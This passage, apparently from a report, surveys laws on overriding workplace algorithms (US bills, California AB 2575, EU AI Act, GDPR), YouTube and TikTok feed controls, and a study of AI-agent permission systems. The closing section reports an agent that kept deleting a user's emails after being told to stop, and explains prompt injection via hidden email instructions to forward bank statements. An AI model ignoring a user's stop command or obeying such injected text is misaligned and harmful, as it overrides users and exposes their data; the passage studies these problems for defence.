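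There are reasons to limit shift changes. A manager who can rearrange shifts freely may favour friends, and each nurse who gets a Sunday off leaves a gap for somebody else to fill. But a warning that a shift has too few experienced nurses is information about patients' safety, not a preference to weigh against other people's. If it goes into the same queue as requests for days off, managers may not answer it until the shift is over.

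## Laws on overriding: American health care bills and European rules

Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient after a sepsis alert, prevailed because a doctor happened to overhear the argument. Some American lawmakers want to give nurses like him a legal right to refuse. Congress has not passed their bill, and California's governor vetoed a similar one. The European Union already has laws on overriding algorithms, but they mostly put duties on the companies that make and use the software. The most important ones do not apply yet.

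### The Right to Override Act

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025. The Senate referred it to its health committee, the last action on record. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would bind almost anyone who employs licensed health professionals, including hospitals, school nurses' offices and health insurers. It would cover older software that applies clinical guidelines as well as models trained on data, so a simple drug interaction warning would count. Professionals who decide whether an insurer will pay for a treatment would be allowed to approve one that the insurer's software had recommended refusing.

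The bill defines overriding an output as "making a decision contrary to such output". This definition works well for a yes/no alert, but it is less clear how it applies to the intensive care doctors who accepted part of a treatment recommendation and postponed the rest.

The bill would require employers to have a policy that lets professionals override an output "in a timely manner" if they judge at the time that overriding it is appropriate for the patient or required by law. It sets no specific time limit, but a nurse who had to wait until the next day for a manager's approval would presumably not have a timely override. Because the policy depends on the nurse's judgment at the time, an override she made for a good reason would not lose its protection just because the patient turned out to have sepsis.

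The bill might not have protected Hart, because a charge nurse ordered him to give the fluids. His employer could argue that he had disobeyed a colleague, not an algorithm's output. He could reply that she gave the order because of the alert, and that the bill forbids hospitals to substitute outputs for a professional's independent judgment. A hospital could exploit this gap by turning every recommendation into a standing order from a manager.

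Employers would also have to train staff in how to use the tool, when and how to override it, how its developers built it and from what data, and its limits and possible biases. Child protection workers in Allegheny County got little of this training, partly because managers feared that workers would manipulate the inputs, and the bill makes no exception for that concern.

Each employer would set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including any union that represents the staff. The committee would advise on policy, meet at least once a quarter and report its findings, which the employer would have to review but could reject entirely. The employer could also adopt its first tool before the committee existed, so the California nurse who wanted a discussion before her hospital introduced a chest sensor might have got one only afterwards.

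Another provision would require employers to prohibit sharing data on who follows or departs from the software if the data names a professional or covers a group so small that its members could be identified. Employers could still share the data to explain a decision to a patient or in a legal case about malpractice, negligence or another violation of the law, and could still review how well the tool performs.

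This would probably reduce the kind of pressure that Allegheny's supervisors felt when managers discussed override rates every month. But the bill does not define sharing, so it is unclear whether a manager who looks up a nurse's record in the hospital's own system is breaking the rule. A strict reading would make it harder to notice a nurse who dismisses every alert without reading it.

### Punishment and remedies under the bill

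The bill would bar employers from punishing a professional for an override that follows these rules. The banned punishments include dismissal, a bad performance review, a more burdensome work schedule and the loss of a doctor's permission to treat patients at a hospital. The bill would separately ban retaliation against people who complain, testify or discuss a possible violation with a co-worker.

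A professional whose employer retaliated could complain to the Department of Labor, which could fine the employer up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations. The bill takes its burden of proof from a law that protects aviation whistleblowers. The worker has to show that the override contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the override.

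She could also sue. A court could award back pay and up to triple damages, and could reinstate her while the case continues. The employer could not rely on a contract that forces disputes into private arbitration. Without proof of a specific loss, a court could set damages of $5,000 to $20,000 for retaliation over an override and $10,000 to $100,000 for retaliation over a complaint.

The remedies are weaker if an employer never gives a nurse a way to override the software. She could report a missing policy, training course or committee to the Department of Health and Human Services, which could impose penalties, and a state attorney general could sue. But she could not sue over it herself. The strongest part of the bill would help people who had already overridden the software and been punished for it.

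All these protections are against the employer. The bill explicitly excludes protection from malpractice or negligence claims over care provided through an override, so a harmed patient could still sue.

### California's AB 2575

California came closer to passing such a law. Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026 after hearing growing concerns about AI from health care workers, according to Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine*. The state's nurses' union and its federation of labour unions sponsored the bill.

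GovBuddy's *AB 2575* lists nine amendments to the bill before both houses passed it on 31 August. The April version still required hospitals to give staff 90 days' notice of a new tool, with a list of its inputs and a description of its training data. Later versions required hospitals to provide most of this only on request, and the final version dropped that requirement. If the governor had signed the bill, nurses would have gained protection for overriding a tool but no new right to learn how it worked.

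A ban on retaliation and a rule about liability remained. *AB 2575* (2026), an April analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives a draft of the ban, under which an employer could not punish a worker "based solely on" overriding a clinical tool or relying on it. The federal bill protects only overriding. If a hospital told a nurse to use a tool and then disciplined her for following it when it was wrong, she would have a claim under the California draft but not under the federal bill.

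The California draft was weaker in another respect, because the word "solely" would let an employer avoid liability by giving a second reason. If a hospital dismissed a nurse for an override and for arriving late twice, she would have to show that the lateness played no part. Under the federal bill's standard, the hospital would have to show that it would have dismissed her for the lateness alone.

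The liability rule dealt with lawsuits by patients. Suppose a hospital buys software that recommends a dangerous dose, a nurse gives it, and the patient sues the developer. The developer may argue that the nurse should have noticed, and that her failure to override was a *superseding cause*, a legal term for a later event that frees whoever made the first mistake from liability. The bill text published by CalMatters would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the tool from using that argument.

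The developer could still have argued that the nurse shared the blame. If a jury valued the harm at $1 million and put 70% of the fault on the developer, its share would be $700,000. A successful superseding cause defence would reduce that to nothing, but the bill would have ruled out that defence. The developer could still reduce its share to $400,000 by persuading the jury that the nurse and the hospital bore 60% of the fault. Special rules about who pays for which kinds of damages would complicate these sums. The bill would also have let defendants present evidence of their precautions, including clear warnings about a tool's limits.

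The rule also would not have applied to malpractice suits against licensed caregivers. A doctor who had chosen a tool for her practice could therefore still have argued that someone else's failure to override it broke the chain of causation.

### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Ortega argued that employers press health workers to defer to AI and that the workers then risk being blamed if it fails. In *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the union National Nurses United describes nurses as the last line of defence for patients and accuses hospital companies of wanting machines to overrule them. Outside the unions, Health Access California and Oakland Privacy also backed the bill. Staff at the California Board of Behavioral Sciences recommended supporting the April version, according to the board's *Bill Analysis* (2026).

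The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, opposed the bill alongside hospitals, insurers and the state's chamber of commerce. Their coalition objected that the bill would burden tools that had worked well for years, such as basic medication alerts, and take up time that clinicians could spend with patients. Technology groups added that it could cover note-taking and scheduling software. They also pointed to radiology, where software that looks for tumours has long taken over part of the radiologist's judgment, with good results.

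The amendments addressed much of this criticism. In April the bill's author agreed to drop the clause that the radiology argument was against, which would have banned technology from replacing or limiting a worker's judgment. The final definition covered only AI that informs diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, and excluded tasks such as booking appointments.

In *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, the California Hospital Association makes a stronger objection, that the bill would have stopped a hospital from acting against a worker who overrode a tool "even when a patient is harmed". If a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert without looking at the patient, and the patient dies, her hospital should be able to discipline her. The April draft preserved the worker's duty to meet the standard of care, so the hospital could say that it was punishing her for failing to assess the patient, not for the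 override. But somebody would then have to decide whether her assessment was adequate.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Azra Bihorac's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), he objected in his veto message that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to settle questions about clinical standards that are beyond that office's expertise.

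The objection is reasonable, but it seems like a reason to change who decides. The commissioner could establish why an employer punished someone and ask a licensing board whether the care was acceptable. The federal bill has a similar weakness because it also sends retaliation cases to labour officials. But its test is whether the professional judged the override appropriate at the time, which officials can investigate without deciding whether she was right.

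According to Bihorac, the veto message does not discuss the liability rule, so we don't know whether Newsom opposed it. California law already prevents a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but after the veto a developer can still try to escape liability by blaming the nurse who didn't overrule the system.

### What California did enact

On the same day, Newsom signed Assemblymember Mia Bonta's AB 1979. Nonalgorithmic summarises its main requirements. Health facilities must take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed clinician's independent judgment when software informs care. AI may not independently perform functions the law reserves for licensed people, and health care chatbots come under the state's medical confidentiality law.

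AB 1979 imposes a duty on the facility rather than giving clinicians a right. A hospital could satisfy it on paper with a policy that lets staff depart from the software. If a manager then gave a worse schedule to a nurse who did so, the nurse might argue that the hospital had failed to take reasonable steps, but could not use the special complaint procedure in AB 2575.

Unions did better outside hospitals. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that the governor signed seven of the nine AI bills unions had pushed for. Both bills he vetoed would have protected health care workers. Johnson quotes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente. Her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. AB 2575 would have done little about this, because she, like the therapists graded by CORE-MI, needs a way to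 dispute a score.

### A contract in Pittsburgh

Nurses can also bargain for protection. On 26 October 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a contract that includes the hospital's first agreement on artificial intelligence. Goldstein reports in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (2026) that the agreement is meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment. The contract covers about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners and runs until 13 October 2029. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) also describes the AI protections as a first.

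The combination makes sense, because software can limit a nurse's judgment without giving her a recommendation. If a scheduling tool leaves a ward short of staff, she may not have time to check an alert before accepting or dismissing it. Neither AB 2575 nor the federal bill sets a minimum number of nurses.

American union contracts usually let the union file a grievance and take it to an arbitrator, which can be easier for a nurse than suing her employer. How much this helps depends on the contract's wording. An arbitrator can more easily enforce a ban on discipline for overrides than a promise to respect clinical judgment, which leaves much more to argue about. Goldstein describes the clause only in outline.

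The nurses also had unusual leverage. Eleven days before ratification, 99% of the nurses who voted had authorised a strike, mainly over staffing. Workers without a union, or with a weaker one, may not get the same terms. The federal bill would leave contracts like this one in force, so a union could use the law as a minimum and bargain for more.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many more occupations. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used to hire or manage workers, judge creditworthiness, or prioritise emergency patients. AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, can also be high-risk.

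Article 14 requires the company that develops such a system, its *provider*, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

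The Act goes further for systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance, requiring people to check a match rather than just allowing them to reject it. At least two competent people must normally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, although there are exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and, if it seems to pose a serious risk, suspend its use and inform the provider. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work, but Article 26 does not itself require their consent.

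Article 14 requires developers to make it possible for users to override software, which the American bills take for granted. The requirement matters when a tool makes rejecting an output slow or impossible. The truck drivers, for example, could overrule a brake assistant only by switching it off, and a legal right not to be punished would not have given them a better way to do it.

But the AI Act gives the overseer no personal claim. Suppose a bank tells a loan officer that she may reject the software's recommendations, then cuts her bonus whenever she does. A regulator could conclude that she lacked real authority and fine the bank up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but she would get none of that money. EU whistleblowing rules protect her if she reports the bank for breaking the Act. The Act does not specifically protect her for overriding the software,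 so for that she would have to rely on her country's employment law.

These duties are also not in force yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU amended the Act and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A European hospital whose sepsis software counts as a medical device therefore has nearly two years before Article 14 applies to it.

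### Contesting an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and helps the person a decision is about rather than the person using the algorithm. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as refusing them a loan. Companies may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law permits them.

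Under Article 22(3), a company that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision has to let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that permits automated decisions has to provide its own safeguards. The person can also complain to a data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation for harm. If she contests the decision, the reviewer may still refuse the loan application for the same reasons.

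Giving an employee the power to override an algorithm can take away the decision subject's right to contest the outcome, because Article 22(3) of the GDPR covers only decisions made by machine alone. If a loan officer reviews each recommendation and can reject it, the decision is no longer purely automated, and the applicant loses that right.

European authorities have tried to prevent companies from exploiting this. Their guidance requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so a clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen does not count. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan.

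How often staff override a tool could therefore become evidence about the applicant's rights. If a bank's employees override the score in only one case in a thousand, the bank will find it hard to show that they are really deciding. A low rate doesn't prove that they aren't, though, because the score may be good. It would help to know whether staff looked at anything else before they agreed with the score.

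### Platform work

Of these European laws, only the EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive explicitly protects a person who overrides an algorithm. It covers companies such as ride-hailing and food delivery apps, which use software to assign jobs, set pay and suspend accounts. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

Platforms have to employ enough people to oversee these systems and evaluate their effects. The overseers need the necessary competence, training and authority, including authority to override automated decisions. Article 10 protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions. For example, if a delivery company's software suspends couriers for slow work when a road closure delayed them, a manager may not punish an employee for reversing 30 of those suspensions in a week.

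Only a human may decide to suspend or close a courier's account, and the courier can ask for an explanation and a review of any decision made by the software or with its help. The platform must reply to a request for review in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay adequate compensation if correction is impossible, and take steps to avoid similar decisions in future.

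The words "took or supported" avoid the problem with the GDPR. A courier who loses pay because of an algorithm can demand a review even if a manager approved the deduction. Because the directive also protects the overseer, the person who hears the complaint has less reason to defer to the software. But the directive covers only platform work, so it doesn't help a nurse with a bad schedule or a warehouse packer with a bad instruction.

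### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who benefits | Who has the duty | Protection | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Override Act (in committee) | Health professionals | Their employers | Ban on punishing an override | Complaint, fines, lawsuit, reinstatement |
| AB 2575 (vetoed) | Health workers, and patients who sue | Employers, developers and deployers | Ban on punishing an override or reliance; limit on one legal defence | Complaint to the Labor Commissioner; patients' lawsuits |
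| AB 1979 (signed) | Licensed clinicians and patients | Health facilities | Reasonable steps to preserve independent judgment | No special procedure for punished clinicians |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Overseers, indirectly | Providers and deployers | Ability and authority to override | Action by regulators |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) (in force) | Decision subjects | Companies that decide by machine alone | Right to human intervention and to contest | Complaint, lawsuit, compensation |
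| Platform Work Directive (due in national law) | Overseers and platform workers | Platforms | Ban on punishing overseers; right to a review | Correction or compensation for workers; national remedies for overseers |

A right that users can enforce themselves helps them more than a duty that only a regulator can enforce, because regulators see few of the cases. But under the American bills, workers could use that right only after their careers had been damaged, and it is difficult to prove why an employer acted. The AI Act could prevent some of these conflicts by making developers and employers prepare for overrides. Hospital workers would ideally have both protections, but at present they have neither, whether in Europe or under American federal legislation specifically about AI.

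The federal bill and AB 2575 also give patients no way to contest a recommendation. Clinicians are expected to act for them, which is usually a fair assumption when a nurse refuses to give a harmful drug, but less convincing when an insurer's employee overrides software that would have approved a treatment. The federal bill protects overrides that deny treatment as well as those that approve it, as long as the employee judges them appropriate for the patient.

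### Does the right to override shift the blame?

A worker who can override a tool may end up taking the blame when it fails. The developer can say that its software only made a suggestion, and the hospital can say that its policy let the nurse reject it. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studied Sepsis Watch, calls this a "moral crumple zone". A person with little control over an automated system absorbs the responsibility for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

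The two American bills deal with different parts of the problem. For AB 2575, the table uses the April wording on retaliation and the final wording on liability.

| What could happen to a nurse | Right to Override Act | AB 2575 |
|---|---|---|
| Her employer punishes her for overriding the tool | Banned | Banned if this is the sole reason |
| Her employer punishes her for following it | Not covered | Banned if this is the sole reason |
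| A patient sues her for negligence | Allowed | Allowed |
| The developer argues that her failure to override ends its own liability | Not covered | Banned |
| The developer argues that she shares the fault | Not covered | Allowed |

The objection is strongest against the federal bill, which would require hospitals to tell nurses that they may override a tool and to train them in when to do so. If a nurse then followed a bad recommendation, the developer's lawyer could cite the policy and training as proof that she should have known better. Data on her past decisions, which the bill otherwise protects, could be used against her in a malpractice case. AB 2575 would have blocked the developer's most extreme argument but still let the jury divide the fault.

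Removing the right to override would not solve this, however. A licensed nurse has a duty to her patient whether or not her employer lets her disagree with the software. Without protection, she can be sued if she gives the wrong dose and fired if she refuses to give it. A ban on retaliation removes the risk of being fired and does not create the risk of being sued. It may somewhat increase the risk of being sued, because she can no longer say she would have lost her job for refusing, but that was never a very good defence against an injured patient's claim.

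The nurse would often not pay the damages herself, because employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence. She could still lose her licence or reputation. If an employer expects to pay for her mistakes and thinks courts will be more lenient with staff who followed the tool, it has a reason to press her to follow it.

The EU has a liability rule that resembles AB 2575 and in one respect goes further. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a defective product and someone else's act or omission together cause an injury, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced. A developer of defective software could not owe a patient less because a nurse failed to override it, though national law may let the developer recover part of the money from others afterwards.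 The patient still has to show that the software was defective, and a sepsis model whose alerts are mostly wrong is not necessarily defective if its developer disclosed that.

There is no evidence yet on who gets blamed in practice under any of these laws. If people blame harmful action more than inaction, as in the research that Kahn and colleagues cite, a nurse risks more blame by overriding advice to do nothing than by following it. But when a tool advises giving a drug, she may risk more by following the advice than by refusing. A ban on retaliation that covers only overrides helps her only in the first case, which is a reason to protect good-faith reliance as well, as California's bill tried to do.

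Whether it is fair to blame the user also depends on whether she could have caught the error. An employee who has to review 600 automated decisions in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If checking one properly takes five minutes, she can check 96 and has to let the other 504 through. Her employer can truthfully say that she had the authority to override all 600. Under the AI Act, a regulator could object that she lacked the necessary support. The two American bills would protect her from punishment for the overrides she made, but neither would give her more time to find the remaining errors.

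## Controls offered to the public: video recommendations and AI agents

Laws on overriding algorithmic suggestions mostly protect people at work. Someone at home who wants fewer horror clips on YouTube, or who lets an AI agent manage her email, depends on the controls the company built into the product. On video platforms, these are mainly buttons for rejecting a recommendation. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or sorting messages, often ask for permission before they act.

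### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

A YouTube viewer who dislikes a recommendation can choose "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", give the video a thumbs-down, or delete it from her watch history. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, published *Quantitative study*, an experiment on how well these controls work. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video and randomly assigned them to groups. In four groups the button sent YouTube one of the four signals, and in a control group it sent nothing.

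Mozilla recorded what YouTube recommended to 22,722 volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022. Only 6,147 of them rejected any videos, about five each on average. Mozilla paired each rejected video with the recommendations that followed, and 24 research assistants judged 44,434 of these pairs. If the two videos were too similar, the later one counted as a "bad recommendation". A machine learning model trained on these judgments estimated the similarity of the other pairs, about 163 million in all.

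Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, compared with 11% for "Not interested". Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* puts the rate of bad recommendations in the control group at about 2.3%. So out of 1,000 later recommendations, about 23 would resemble a given rejected video if the viewer's click had no effect, about 20 if she used "Not interested", and about 13 if she used "Don't recommend channel". These counts are rough because Mozilla measured the reductions on video pairs that it had mostly selected with the model, and these pairs included an unusually large share of bad recommendations.

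Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result for one of the buttons. In August 2022 they ran 140 simulated viewers, each with its own account. Each viewer watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or atheist criticism of religion, and then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic using a single method.

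| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Reduction in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for recommended ones |

Persistence probably explains part of the difference. The simulated viewers that used "Not interested" pressed it repeatedly without watching anything in between. Mozilla's volunteers rejected a few videos and went on using YouTube as usual, so some of them may have watched more videos like the ones they had rejected. Mozilla's figures are closer to what a viewer can expect from an occasional click, while Liu and colleagues' figures are closer to what sustained effort could achieve. Liu and colleagues also used small samples, with 50 homepage recommendations for each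 combination of topic and method.

Persistence does not explain why the two studies rank the buttons differently. In the simulation, "Don't recommend channel" removed nearly all videos from the blocked channels, but other channels on the same topic still filled 16% to 24% of the homepage. Mozilla found this button the most effective even when it compared only videos from different channels.

Both studies found that the controls had less effect on recommendations beside a video than on those on the homepage. Liu and colleagues detected no significant effect beside a video with any method. Mozilla suggests that YouTube relies less on past feedback when it has data on what the viewer is currently watching.

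### YouTube's reply

YouTube objected that Mozilla had tested the buttons for something they were not meant to do. A spokesperson said in Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* that viewers can block a video or a channel, but that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. The Independent also quotes the company as complaining that Mozilla's report ignored how its systems actually work.

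The first objection is partly right. In one of Mozilla's examples, a volunteer rejected a Fox News video in which the host Tucker Carlson attacked Justin Trudeau, then got one in which Carlson talked about transgender people. Mozilla counted this as a bad recommendation, but the volunteer may have objected to the first video's subject rather than its host. Mozilla concedes that one click may not be enough reason to suppress a whole topic.

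However, the objection does not cover blocked channels. After volunteers pressed "Don't recommend channel", about 0.1% of their later recommendations came from the rejected channel, compared with 0.4% in the control group. Mozilla could not rule out that some people had gone back to the channel themselves, but thought this unlikely to explain every case. The simulation also casts some doubt on YouTube's account, because repeated use of "Not interested" nearly filtered out a whole topic.

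### Removing one video and changing what comes next

Clicking "Not interested" on YouTube removes one video from the screen and gives the system some evidence about the viewer, which it weighs against everything else it has recorded. Suppose a viewer has watched 60 videos about the war in Ukraine and now rejects one that shows dead soldiers. The system has 60 signals in favor of recommending more videos about the war and one against. The one against is ambiguous, because she may be tired of the war or may want news of it without images of corpses.

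In Herrmann's terms, her click is both an intervention in one case and a reconfiguration for later ones, but she doesn't learn how much the click changed or how long the change will last. Mozilla recommends that a button's label state the result, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic", instead of the signal the button sends. YouTube would then have to deliver that result or choose a more modest label.

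In a survey by Liu and colleagues, weighted to represent American adults who use YouTube, 44% did not know that YouTube had a "Not interested" button. Among people who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. YouTube puts the button in a menu behind three dots, whereas Mozilla's button needed one click. Volunteers who saw Mozilla's button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those without it. This difference was not statistically significant because a few people clicked very often, but it became significant when Mozilla excluded the heaviest users (the rates were then 50 and 23).

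### TikTok and the returning topic

A newer audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tested whether topics return after users reject them on TikTok, which infers people's interests largely from how long they watch each video. The researchers found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, so they could treat the copies differently and compare the results.

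In one experiment on TikTok, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". That last share was not significantly different from what a new account would see. So the button worked, but TikTok hides it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

Kaplan and colleagues then had some of the accounts start watching the topic again. They ran this test five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, and counted a "relapse" if the account saw significantly more of the topic than a copy that kept rejecting it.

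| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A relapse is arguably what the viewer wants when the topic is cooking, because she has started watching recipes again. It is more worrying for someone who is trying to stop gambling and gives in one evening. But the accounts in the experiment watched every video on the topic that appeared among the next 200, so the results do not show how TikTok would respond to a single lapse. The accounts also had no other interests that could have filled the feed.

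### What platforms now have to offer

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them easily where the recommendations appear. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not use profiling, meaning predictions about a person based on data about them. The Act also bans interfaces that manipulate users' choices.

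None of these rules specifies how well a "Not interested" button must work or requires platforms to let viewers exclude a topic. A viewer who wants her usual recommendations without horror clips may gain little from a feed that isn't based on her tastes at all.

Platforms can also make the option without profiling hard to find or keep. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a case that the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta. The group argued that the option was hard to find on Facebook and Instagram, and that the apps went back to the profiled feed when users reopened them or moved between sections. In October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam largely agreed and ordered Meta to make users' choice last. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, made a related complaint to the Belgian regulator in March 2026, alleging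 that YouTube's design steers people towards the profiled feed.

The Act also requires independent audits of the largest platforms. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined selected audit reports, including their coverage of recommender systems, and found inconsistent methods and a lack of technical depth. Readers may therefore learn less about a platform's controls from a report that finds it compliant than from an experiment like the one on TikTok.

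YouTube has added a more direct control. Viewers can describe what they want in words, such as guided meditations under ten minutes, and get a separate "custom feed". heise online's *YouTube* contrasts this with the older buttons, which only let people tell the algorithm what they did not want. YouTube first tested the feature in November 2025, and Android Authority's *YouTube now lets you create a 'custom feed' about anything you want* (2026) dates the wider American release to 27 May. Social Media Today reports that YouTube later allowed up to eight feeds per person.

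The custom feed gives a viewer more control over a separate page, but it doesn't replace her main feed. YouTube says that videos watched there may influence the main recommendations, and that a prompt expires after 30 days without use. A viewer who wants the war footage off her homepage still needs the old buttons.

### An experiment with AI agents

A poor recommendation usually wastes a few seconds of a viewer's time, but an AI agent can spend a user's money or delete her files. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her request was only an instruction to a language model, whereas a real permission system needs separate software that blocks each action until the user,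 or a rule she has set, allows it.

In August 2026 Yan compared three such systems in a simulation. Of the 121 people who completed it, 113 remained after exclusions for reasons such as how long they took. All lived in the United States and none worked in the software industry. They supervised an assistant that proposed 18 actions over an imaginary day. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport for $35. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages, went beyond the request.

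One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model reviewed the actions first. It let eight through and referred ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. The third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories went ahead automatically.

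| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Necessary actions blocked | 5.9% | 3.1% | at least 2.9% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules stopped the fewest overreaching actions. After correction for multiple comparisons, their gap with the group that approved everything was still statistically significant, but their gap with the group that had model review was not. Yan had added 19 of the 35 people in the rules group after random assignment ended, and excluding those 19 made the gaps slightly larger.

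The rules did not reliably save time either. The groups did not differ reliably in how hard participants found the work, which they rated on a seven-point scale, or in how much in control they felt.

### Why the rules gave little protection

Most of the rules left the decision until the action came up. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Under the "ask" rules, users were asked about 199 overreaching actions and approved 133 (67%). People who had to decide on every action approved only 40% of the overreaching ones.

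These two rates are not quite comparable, because "never" rules had already removed some of the actions people were likely to refuse. But even with those actions counted, 60% of all overreaching actions went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group without them. Yan's experiment cannot show why, but having written rules may have made people feel protected, so they looked less closely at the remaining requests.

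Some approvals were reasonable. The assistant overreached when it offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, but nearly everyone let it, probably because a helpful human assistant might do the same. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulation, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later got a request because of an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those the participant approved it. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, or just clicked "allow".

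The broad categories made firm rules risky. A "never" rule for deletion would have saved an old work timesheet, but it would also have stopped the assistant from deleting an obvious advertisement. In total, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. This risk can't fully explain people's reluctance to set firm rules. Every action involving private information was an overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would not have blocked any necessary actions. Still, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", though they could not have known this in advance.

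A "never" rule might also fail in a real product, because the software has to recognise which category an action belongs to. In the experiment, Yan had assigned the categories by hand. In a separate test, a language model categorised 120 software tools using their names, descriptions and input formats. Simulated "never" rules based on its labels missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

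### What "allow this action?" leaves out

If an AI agent asks "Allow access to your email?", the user cannot tell whether she is letting it look up one flight confirmation or read everything she receives from now on. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a permission system must establish whose authority the agent is using, for what task, on which service and within what limits. The agent may also pass the task to a program the user has never heard of, which then acts with her authority.

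Users also need to know why an agent is asking for permission. An agent that reads an inbox may come across a stranger's message containing hidden instructions, for example to forward the user's bank statements. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. If the agent then asks "Send email?", the user may assume that the email is part of the task she gave it. She would be more likely to notice the problem if the request showed the recipient, the attachment, and the incoming message that prompted it.

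Each request shown to Yan's participants described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, but people still approved many actions that nobody had asked for. The requests did not point out which actions went beyond the user's instructions, so users had to remember what they had asked for and check each action against it.

### How approval becomes routine

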